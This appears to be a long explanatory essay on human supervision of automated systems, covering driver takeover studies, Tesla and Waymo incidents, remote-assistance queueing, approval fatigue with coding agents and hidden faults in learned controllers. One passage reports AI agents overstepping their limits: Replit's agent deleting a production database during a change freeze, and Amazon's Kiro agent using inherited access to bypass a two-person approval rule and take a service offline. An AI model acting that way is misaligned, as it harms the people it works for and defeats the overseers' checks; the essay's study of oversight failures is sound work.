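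### Failures that come with no alarm

A driver learns from a takeover request that something is wrong and that the controller will not deal with it. Without a request, the driver has to work this out from the car's behaviour, such as its failure to slow down, and by the time that is obvious there may be little distance left in which to respond. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) calls these situations prompted and unprompted, and notes that most evidence on critical situations after automated driving comes from systems that prompt the driver. A partial automation system may also prompt the driver, for example by announcing that it is disengaging, but it cannot do so for an obstacle it has not detected.

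In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one when the same study tested both conditions. Across all studies, takeover times were slightly shorter without a request, averaging 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but only 34 of the 520 averages came from such conditions. The overall comparison probably differs because studies without requests mostly concerned Level 2, where drivers are supposed to be watching the road already. A driver who never intervenes also has no takeover time to include in an average.

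The more recent simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared partial automation with ordinary driving. Participants responded later to three hazards when the car was driving than when they were, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted proactively. Someone already driving can ease off the accelerator on a suspicion, whereas a supervisor has to decide to interrupt a car that may be about to slow down anyway.

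### Eyes on the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would intervene without being prompted, using a track in Sweden. Their 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but not on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself behind a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h, almost faultlessly, for 30 minutes. The lead vehicle then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag. Pipkorn and colleagues put the remaining distance to the obstacle at about 60 metres, or three seconds. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a crest about eight seconds earlier.

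In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen had read a manual on the car's limitations and their own responsibility. The remaining 60 had taken a half-hour class, which explained that the car did not detect objects in the road and showed a video of a driver having to avoid one. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of those who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle.

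Holding the wheel made no detectable difference to how often drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers required to hold it crashed, seven of them with their hands on it, compared with seven of the 30 who had taken the same class but could let go. A moderate benefit could go undetected in groups of this size. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel may help more in other failures, such as an abrupt steering error, which a driver might counter by reflex.

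Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch in expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. One said he had almost steered, but did not "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. Several drivers said they had trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance well. Keeping lane and distance is poor evidence of how the car would respond to an object in the road, which it encountered only once.

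The timing of the drivers' responses supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues coded video of the same 76 people and grouped them by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same point, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the median low-trust driver began steering 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the median high-trust driver only 1.10 seconds before. All 21 crashes occurred among the 46 high-trust drivers, and about half of those who crashed never steered.

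Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge danger by how fast an object grows in their view. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more of this growth before acting, just as someone who thinks failures are rare needs stronger evidence to recognise one. Under this account, drivers act late because they are slow to recognise that the car will not brake, and reminding them to look ahead does not address this.

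Drivers' expectations may not fully explain the crashes. In the group that took the class, about half of the drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last 15 seconds, a much larger share than among those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit a bag had reason to say they had trusted the car. Since no group faced the obstacle without both instructions and reminders, the experiments cannot show how many crashes those measures prevented.

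The 28% figure should not be applied to public roads. Researchers rode in the car, there was no other traffic, and some participants assumed that hitting the object would be harmless. But the empty track also made the obstacle easier to avoid. Most of those who avoided it did so by steering, and only six of the 55 braked. On a busy motorway, the next lane might not have been free.

### Mode confusion and harmful interventions

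Drivers find it even harder to recognise that the controller will not act when they are wrong about what it is doing. This mistaken belief about which functions the system is performing is called mode confusion. A driver may think that the car is still steering itself when it no longer is, which leaves nobody steering. A driver who does not realise that the system is still active may instead struggle against its steering.

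Partial automation makes it easy to be confused about who is in control because small movements can transfer control. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study based on interviews with drivers, one Tesla owner describes how hard it is not to switch off Autopilot by accident. The car checks for the driver's hands by sensing force on the wheel, but too much force disengages the system, so a driver who responds to a reminder can end up steering alone. The drivers interviewed evidently noticed the change in the cases they described, so their accounts show how such confusion could start but not how often it leads to danger.

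A supervisor can also cause harm by intervening when the controller is working properly. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, six of the 30 drivers steered away from the inflatable car, five of them after their own car had begun to brake for it. Two of the six did not know they had steered. Four said they wanted to follow the lead vehicle into the oncoming lane, which was empty on the track but might not be on a public road. The driver who had been asleep pressed the accelerator when asked to press the brake after the car had stopped.

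These interventions complicate the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Encouraging drivers to act on weak evidence makes sense if a false alarm means only a needless touch of the brake. But a needless swerve can do as much damage as a miss, and pressing the wrong pedal can turn a harmless situation into a fatal one. The miss probability counts only uncorrected controller failures, so it leaves out this harm.

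### The crash near Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street near Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is partial automation despite its name. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. Data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, and the street's speed limit was 30 mph.

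The report does not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. He told police that he lost consciousness with Autopilot on, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The same article reports searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches are consistent with him finding the system too timid and wanting more speed, but they do not establish what he intended that evening. He may also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or pressed it while unconscious. The police arrested him on a manslaughter charge, as ABC News reported in *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), but the charge does not establish why he pressed the accelerator.

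The NTSB's preliminary report names no cause and warns that its information may change, although The Next Web also writes that the NTSB blamed the driver and not the software. The report says that the driver "manually overrode" the system but does not say that the system switched off, so it leaves open whether the software was still steering and whether the driver knew. It also does not say whether the car would have made the turn without his input. If it would have, the controller had not failed, and the override created the danger. Investigators could still ask why the car accepted full acceleration towards a house at the end of a 30 mph street.

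The NTSB expected to publish the probable cause 12 to 24 months after opening its investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, which means mid-2027 at the earliest. It does not appear to have released further findings by early October 2026.

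## Supervising from a distance and supervising many systems at once

The drivers in the experiments and crashes above each supervised one car from inside it. Companies that run driverless vehicles rely on office workers, often in another city, who each serve many vehicles. Distance limits what these workers can see and how quickly their replies can reach a vehicle. A worker may also be busy with one vehicle when another needs help. People who approve the actions of several software agents have this second problem too, even when the agents run on the computer in front of them.

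### Remote driving and remote assistance

Delay matters much more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant, who leaves the driving to the vehicle. The remote driver sees the road late, and each command takes time to reach the vehicle. If the delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, a vehicle moving at 30 mph travels almost seven metres because of the delay alone, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

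*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarizes answers that seven developers of autonomous vehicles gave the US senator. For several of the companies, it gives average one-way delays between vehicle and remote worker, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from vehicle to worker but only 80 in the other direction, so a single one-way figure can mislead. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

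Most of the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their workers do not drive the vehicles, but Tesla said its workers can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, said some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. In a letter released by Markey's office, the developer Aurora described an industry best practice in which the assistant gives information or advice and the vehicle's software alone determines how to carry it out safely.

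That definition is accurate about who operates the brakes, but it can understate the assistant's influence. When a stopped vehicle is waiting for the assistant's answer, that answer may determine whether the vehicle moves.

### One request, from question to action

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop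 arms were still out, but did not hit anyone.

For a request of this kind, the software has to detect its own uncertainty, choose a question and send it with the camera images. A worker has to be free, look at the images and answer. The software then accepts or rejects the answer, and the vehicle acts. An error at any of these steps can produce the wrong action.

The worker's view is the first limitation. Cameras may miss something that a person in the car would notice by leaning forward or opening a window, and a passing van or low sun can hide a stop arm. The picture may also be out of date by the time the answer arrives. Network delay alone probably does not explain the answer in Austin, because the stop arms stayed out and Waymo's typical one-way delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, though an individual connection can be much slower.

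The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In Austin, a single question asked whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so it is unclear which part the worker meant to answer with "No". The question also didn't state that the car would drive on after a "No". A worker who was unsure might have answered differently if asked whether the car should keep waiting. The NTSB has not determined why the worker said "No", so the wording is only one possible explanation.

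Software that can reject a wrong answer provides some protection. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, and Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's staff argue that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. More generally, a vehicle requests help when its own evidence is inconclusive, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting the reply. It can still brake for a child its sensors detect, but if it asked for help because it was unsure about the bus's signals, it is much less able to detect that a worker has misread them.

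A remote worker who responds to requests cannot help if the vehicle sends none. The NTSB describes a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, that braked from 17 mph but struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries. All of the remote worker's reported actions came after the collision, when the worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Even a driver in the seat can have too little time to take over, and a remote worker who is not watching the vehicle has no chance to do so.

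### The other school buses in Austin

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin since the previous autumn. The company explained those cases differently in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle regulator. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on to clear the road.

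Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, the last on 14 November. It installed a fix across the affected fleet between 5 and 17 November and recorded no collisions. The recall report does not mention remote assistance. By Waymo's account, these were controller failures that began with a software change and could happen without an answer from a remote worker.

The January case happened after the correction. The car stopped as it should have and moved only after a worker wrongly answered "No". That answer was an active error, although a poor image or a confusing prompt may have contributed. The worker was in Michigan, so the lack of an American driving licence, which Markey's staff ask about, does not fit well as an explanation. That concern arises mainly from Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines.

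Human drivers made the same mistake that morning. Four passenger vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car moved, and another followed it past. The misjudgement was therefore not unique to remote work, though this does not excuse the wrong answer. One of the four vehicles passed while the car's request was awaiting a reply. The worker may have seen it on the cameras and taken it as a sign that the road was open, but this is speculation, and the NTSB does not suggest it.

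The official documents therefore link a remote worker's answer to one passing, but do not show that remote workers caused the others. The NTSB is still investigating the January case and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has also begun examining a passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

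On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the correction had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The article places the January car behind the bus, but the NTSB, working from video, reports that it approached from the opposite direction. If many of the later cases resemble the January one, another software correction that only trained the cars to stop would not prevent them.

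### Seventy workers for 3,000 vehicles

How carefully a worker can consider each question depends partly on how many others are waiting. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one worker for every 43 vehicles. About half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan and the rest are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

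The ratio of 70 workers to 3,000 vehicles is only a rough guide. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, which leaves fewer people for routine questions, but some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that one worker is on duty.

Waymo's workers respond only to requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so the ratio does not mean that each worker watches 43 cars. Responding only to requests spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that dulls a supervisor's attention, but it also means that the software determines when a person looks. The workload depends on how often the vehicles request help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that figure.

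### Why waiting times rise so steeply

A calculation with invented request rates shows how much that missing figure matters. Suppose one worker serves a group of vehicles, each of which sends a request every two hours on average, and answering takes 1.5 minutes. Utilisation is the share of the worker's time that requests take up:

utilisation = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

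For 40 vehicles this is 40 × 0.5 × 0.025, or 50%. The worker is free half of the time, yet some requests still have to wait because several happen to arrive close together. The simplest model of a queue with one server assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), and that the worker takes requests in order. Under those assumptions,

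mean wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

The wait is the time before the worker starts on a request, and the answer itself takes another 1.5 minutes on average.

| Vehicles per worker | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0.5 minutes |
| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |
| 80 | 100% | grows without limit |

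Going from 40 to 72 vehicles increases the worker's load by 80% but makes the average wait nine times as long. A busy worker has little spare time to clear a backlog, so each chance cluster of requests delays many later ones. A manager who looked only at the ratio of vehicles to workers might not realize how much longer the waits are with 76 vehicles than with 60.

The model overstates waits at a large centre, where any free worker can take the next request. If ten workers share 720 vehicles, utilisation is still 90%, but the mean wait falls to about one minute. At the invented request rate, Waymo's whole fleet would keep about 38 of the 70 workers busy, and waits would normally be very short.

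Sharing works so well because requests in the model are independent, so when one group of vehicles is busy, another is usually quiet. Requests are no longer independent when a single event makes many vehicles ask for help together. If all 40 vehicles assigned to one worker sent a request at the same moment, the average wait would be 29 minutes and the last vehicle would wait almost an hour. A shared centre can also be overloaded. If each request takes 1.5 minutes, 70 workers can answer 2,800 an hour. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each sending one request every two hours, sends 1,500 an hour. If that rate doubled to 3,000 an hour, the queue would keep growing until conditions improved.

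### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation before crossing, and the car waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion in some cases.

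The timing fits the queue calculation. Some signals were out by about noon but caused the cars little trouble, and requests did not rise far above their usual level until around 5 p.m. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves.

Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the disruption the backlog caused. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach a worker at all, which would have looked the same to onlookers. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, attributed the stoppage to an "operational management failure" and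 not to faulty software in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the software's threshold for requesting confirmation and the number of workers on duty are parts of the same design. A cautious threshold that causes no trouble in a small fleet can produce more requests than the workers can handle in a large one.

A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the road could require freeing particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car as independent may struggle to free them in the right order. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival could spend a minute and a half on a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer.

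Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that it was now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces requests when they are most likely to overwhelm the workers, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the workers' answers had prevented a mistake, which Waymo did not report.

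### Approving what software agents do

The same arithmetic applies to someone who approves a software agent's actions. Suppose a programmer runs five coding agents, each of which requests approval 12 times an hour, and understanding a request properly takes one minute. Utilisation is then 100%, which leaves the programmer no time for their own work. If the programmer spends only ten seconds on each request, utilisation falls to 17% and the queue disappears.

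The handling time in the road example was fixed, but in practice a reviewer can shorten it by approving requests without reading them. An overloaded robotaxi centre leaves cars stationary where everyone can see them, but if an overloaded reviewer approves requests unread, every agent can keep working and the log will still show a human decision beside each action.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the existing term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention caused by repeated approval prompts. They argue that the number of prompts is only part of the burden. To judge one action, the reviewer may need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done, which tools it is using and what it has passed to them. Agents generate this material faster than people can read it. The reviewer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. This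 position paper draws on other people's research and has no experiment of its own.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. Participants described skimming summaries and approving commands they had not examined. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided to check less because the task was unimportant, while others noticed the lapse only when something went wrong. Because the interviewers asked for examples of lapses, the answers do not measure how common such lapses are.

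The researchers then gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, faulty in a way that automatic checks caught, or faulty in a way that the checks did not catch. Each participant worked under all three conditions while the researchers recorded their gaze, clicks, typing, heart signals and ratings of their own performance. Participants readily identified the faults that the checks caught but often missed the others, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

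Some participants looked at the code and still missed the fault. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed it, and others produced evidence of it but misinterpreted that evidence. A reviewer could therefore appear active in a record of clicks and eye movements without testing anything relevant. Similarly, some drivers on the Swedish track watched an obstacle approach and expected the car to handle it.

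The experiment concerned finished code, so it is indirect evidence about approval prompts. Users can run a finished program to review it, whereas someone approving a command must predict its effects. But a program may also be harder to review because it can contain hundreds of lines, while a command may have only one. Participants also knew that the researchers were recording their eyes and pulse, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

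Failed checks helped participants because they pointed to a problem somebody had anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that an agent would follow its stated plan. Both assumptions save time and are usually right, but developers who rely on them will miss the errors that neither the tests nor the plan reveals, which are the ones that most need a human reviewer.

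Some failures result from decisions that no reviewer ever sees. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly documented incidents in which an agent's interaction with people went wrong. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. More attentive reviewers would not have prevented either outcome if the agent never submitted the decision for review.

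Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and found all 12 both where users took part in each step and where the agent led the work. They conclude that an approval checkpoint does not by itself make an agent safe. However, the incidents can't be used to measure how much checkpoints help. They come from public databases that favour newsworthy failures, and a bad command stopped by an approval prompt rarely makes the news. There is also no matching count of tasks that went well.

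Wang and colleagues note that developers often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and approving every step. Approving every step generates so many requests that people are tempted to stop reading them. Approving only some steps requires a rule for selecting them. If the rule misses a dangerous step, the reviewer is never asked about it, just as a remote assistant is not called when a vehicle misclassifies a hazard as open road. The choice is harder when agents direct other agents, because the number of actions can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems.

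## Errors built into the learned controller

When software mistakes a hazard for open road, it doesn't warn the driver or a remote assistant. These mistakes often begin with decisions people made months earlier. Missy Cummings, an engineer who spent 20 years designing and testing unmanned systems, argues that automation has moved human error without removing it.

Supporters of driverless cars often cite the statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes. NHTSA, which published the figure, described the driver's error as only the last event in the causal chain and warned against reading it as the cause. Cummings, who had served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, starts from this statistic in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She writes that the role of human error has "merely shifted from the end of a chain of events to the beginning", where people write the software,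 and that such errors are far harder to mitigate because they are latent.

Reason used the same idea to give almost the opposite advice, because people can look for latent failures in advance. That works well for a staffing rota or a maintenance manual, but nobody can find the faults in a trained model by reading it. Cummings's phrase "the coding of the AI itself" is also too narrow for a learned controller. People choose the controller's objective, label its examples, select its tests and decide when to update it, and they can make a latent error at each step.

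### From specification to maintenance

Developers decide what the controller should do and how training will score it. Suppose the score penalises hard braking because passengers dislike it, so the controller learns to brake gently. Gentle braking is comfortable on most days, but on a few it doesn't stop the vehicle in time. The supervisor sees smooth driving until there is no longer enough room to stop.

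A controller can also detect a hazard and respond to it wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the software could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the fault lay in an objective, a rule or something else. A person in the driver's seat would have felt the car slow, thought it was beginning to respond correctly, and had good reason to wait before intervening.

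Developers next decide which categories the model will use, and people then label thousands of examples with them. A scheme that contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist" has no obvious place for someone walking beside a bicycle, so two labellers may give the same picture different labels. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car repeatedly changed its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle before it hit and killed her. If the car has a display, it may show the supervisor the wrong symbol or one that flickers between two categories, but a supervisor watching the road sees only that the car has not slowed.

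Gaps in the training data make algorithms brittle, meaning that they cannot cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions (Cummings, 2021, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*). Cummings's examples include lane markings partly covered by snow, a traffic sign behind a branch, and a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. A person can infer the hidden part of the sign from experience, but a brittle algorithm cannot, so engineers usually collect more pictures of hidden signs. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" because every new sensor or set of conditions needs its own data.

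Cummings also argued in 2021 that machine learning fundamentally lacks the reasoning that such situations demand. That claim is harder to defend now that driverless cars carry paying passengers in several large cities, but gaps in their abilities continue to appear. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Several cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas. An observer would see a car with this fault hold its lane and speed just as it does on an open road.

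Testing can miss these gaps if the test set underrepresents the same conditions as the training data. Suppose a model misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at dusk, and is tested on 10,000 pictures of one pedestrian each, 200 of them taken at dusk. It misses 98 pedestrians by day and 40 at dusk, an overall rate of about 1.4%. If a quarter of the pedestrians on the road appear at dusk, the true rate is 5.75%, about four times as high. The testers' choice of pictures misleads the supervisor about when the controller is reliable, and because that choice does not itself cause a failure to watch for, the first failure at dusk comes as a surprise.

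Cummings describes two kinds of weak evidence that companies mistake for testing. One is a demonstration on a sunny day and a well-marked road, which shows little about performance in harder conditions. The other is the track record of an older product. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for more than fifty years, and she says people assumed that the 737 MAX's new control software did not need the scrutiny a new component would get.

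Integrating components can create faults that none of them has alone. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a clash between a new prediction method and the function that kept cars from obstructing buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then kept going. This failure is especially misleading for a supervisor, who may take the stop as evidence that the car has recognised the bus and relax just before it moves off.

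Finally, the world can change after release. Cummings defines model drift as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right outputs, and gives the example of a fleet that moves to a city with different buses. She also notes that a car can behave differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. In either case, a supervisor who has watched the car do well for months sees it get worse at one thing, and nothing on the display marks the change.

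Developers cannot anticipate all of this. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, distinguishes risks that engineers can identify in a design from those they discover only in operation. Remedies for the second kind include taking the system offline and avoiding hazardous missions. Waymo took a similar approach after the flood, tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps on the same day, but it had not finished a full remedy when the Los Angeles Times published *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* in mid-May 2026.

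### The Cruise car and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cummings uses the crash to illustrate the need to keep models up to date. In her account, Cruise blamed a model that had predicted the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus and discarded correct data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

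Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA eleven days after the crash, confirms that a prediction error caused it but describes a different mechanism. The software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section along, so the car began braking too late.

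Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a post on the company's website, adds that the car had recognised that the bus could bend. That is hard to reconcile with a model that treated it as a normal bus. Neither document mentions rejected lidar data, although the software did give more weight to its prediction about the front section than to the visible movement of the rear section. Both accounts come from Cruise, which had an interest in presenting the fault as narrow, but they are more detailed than Cummings's summary, and one is a formal report to a regulator.

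The filing also makes model drift an unlikely explanation. It traces the fault to a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise says its cars met buses like this one every day, so the relevant change was in the software. Cummings used the case to make a point about maintenance, but it better supports her main argument, because someone at Cruise approved a release with a hidden fault. The fault did no damage until a bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. It is unclear from the filing whether the faulty prediction came from a trained model or a hand-written assumption.

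The collision happened at about 10 mph and injured nobody. If a driver had been in the car, the first sign of trouble would have been an ordinary bus slowing down ahead while the car did not. The software estimated the bus's movement incorrectly and had no contrary estimate that could have triggered an alarm.

### Why the controller may give no warning

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, but the score can be very high even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A car that alerted the driver only when confidence fell below 90% could therefore fail to warn of an unfamiliar situation.

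Consider a simple classifier that sorts what lies ahead into "clear road", "vehicle" and "pedestrian". It calculates a score for each category, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

confidence in category i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all categories

Suppose the pale roof of an overturned lorry produces scores of 5 for clear road, 1 for vehicle and 0 for pedestrian. The confidence in clear road is then 148/(148 + 2.7 + 1), or about 98%. That figure only compares the three categories with one another. It does not measure how closely the picture resembles anything in the training data, and the formula has no term for "none of these".

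Developers can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on test pictures. If the model is right on 9,800 of the 10,000 pictures to which it gives 98% confidence, they call it well calibrated. But this is an average. The 10,000 could include 100 pictures taken in low sun, of which the model gets only 40 right, and the total could still be 9,800. In a car driving west at sunset, the model would then give 98% confidence to answers that are wrong more often than right.

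Software can detect some kinds of uncertainty. Waymo's cars, for example, sent queries to remote workers about dark traffic signals and a school bus. Cummings's conclusion that such models cannot judge whether their own estimates are good enough for the situation is therefore somewhat too strong. Developers can also train a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to tune it on the kinds they can anticipate. Low confidence is therefore a useful reason to request help, although high confidence is weak evidence that help is unnecessary. An independent backup controller is valuable partly because it won't necessarily make the same mistake as the model.

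Even when software detects uncertainty, its response can be dangerous. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across the path of an oncoming Toyota Prius. Cummings, drawing on a report by the safety expert Michael Woon, writes that the car had chosen a feasible path, but the software then predicted that the Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. A person in the driver's seat would have had to notice the sudden stop, realize it was a mistake, and accelerate out of the way.

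### When an update moves the failures

A supervisor who cannot rely on warnings has to learn from experience where the controller tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem and showed that an update that makes a model more accurate can still make the person and the model perform worse together, if the new version makes mistakes where the person had learned to trust the old one.

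In an invented example, a driver supervises a car through 9,000 ordinary junctions and 1,000 sets of roadworks. The old software fails at one junction in 1,000 and at one set of roadworks in ten. The driver has learned this pattern, so they watch closely at roadworks and relax at junctions. They miss 10% of failures at roadworks and 70% at junctions. A software update then makes the car much better at roadworks and slightly worse at junctions.

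| | Failures at junctions | Failures at roadworks | All controller failures | Failures the driver misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 9 | 100 | 109 | 16.3 |
| New software | 45 | 30 | 75 | 34.5 |

The controller fails 31% less often, but the number of uncorrected failures more than doubles. A developer who looked only at the third column of numbers would release the update.

The driver will eventually adjust, but only after experiencing failures at junctions, and those failures are still rare. A message about the update could help if the developer knew where the new failures were. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They also proposed a training objective that penalises new mistakes more heavily but sacrifices some overall accuracy. In their tests on three high-stakes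 classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

Their work concerned people deciding whether to accept a model's advice, and driving is faster than that task and gives less feedback. The Cruise and Waymo cases show that real updates can introduce new faults into familiar situations, though they don't test the effect on a supervisor because no driver was supervising the cars. A software release introduced Cruise's fault, and the school-bus recall covers Waymo software released from 20 August 2025 onward, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Someone who had watched Waymo's cars stop properly for school buses in the spring would have been badly prepared for how they behaved in September.

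### Correcting a whole fleet

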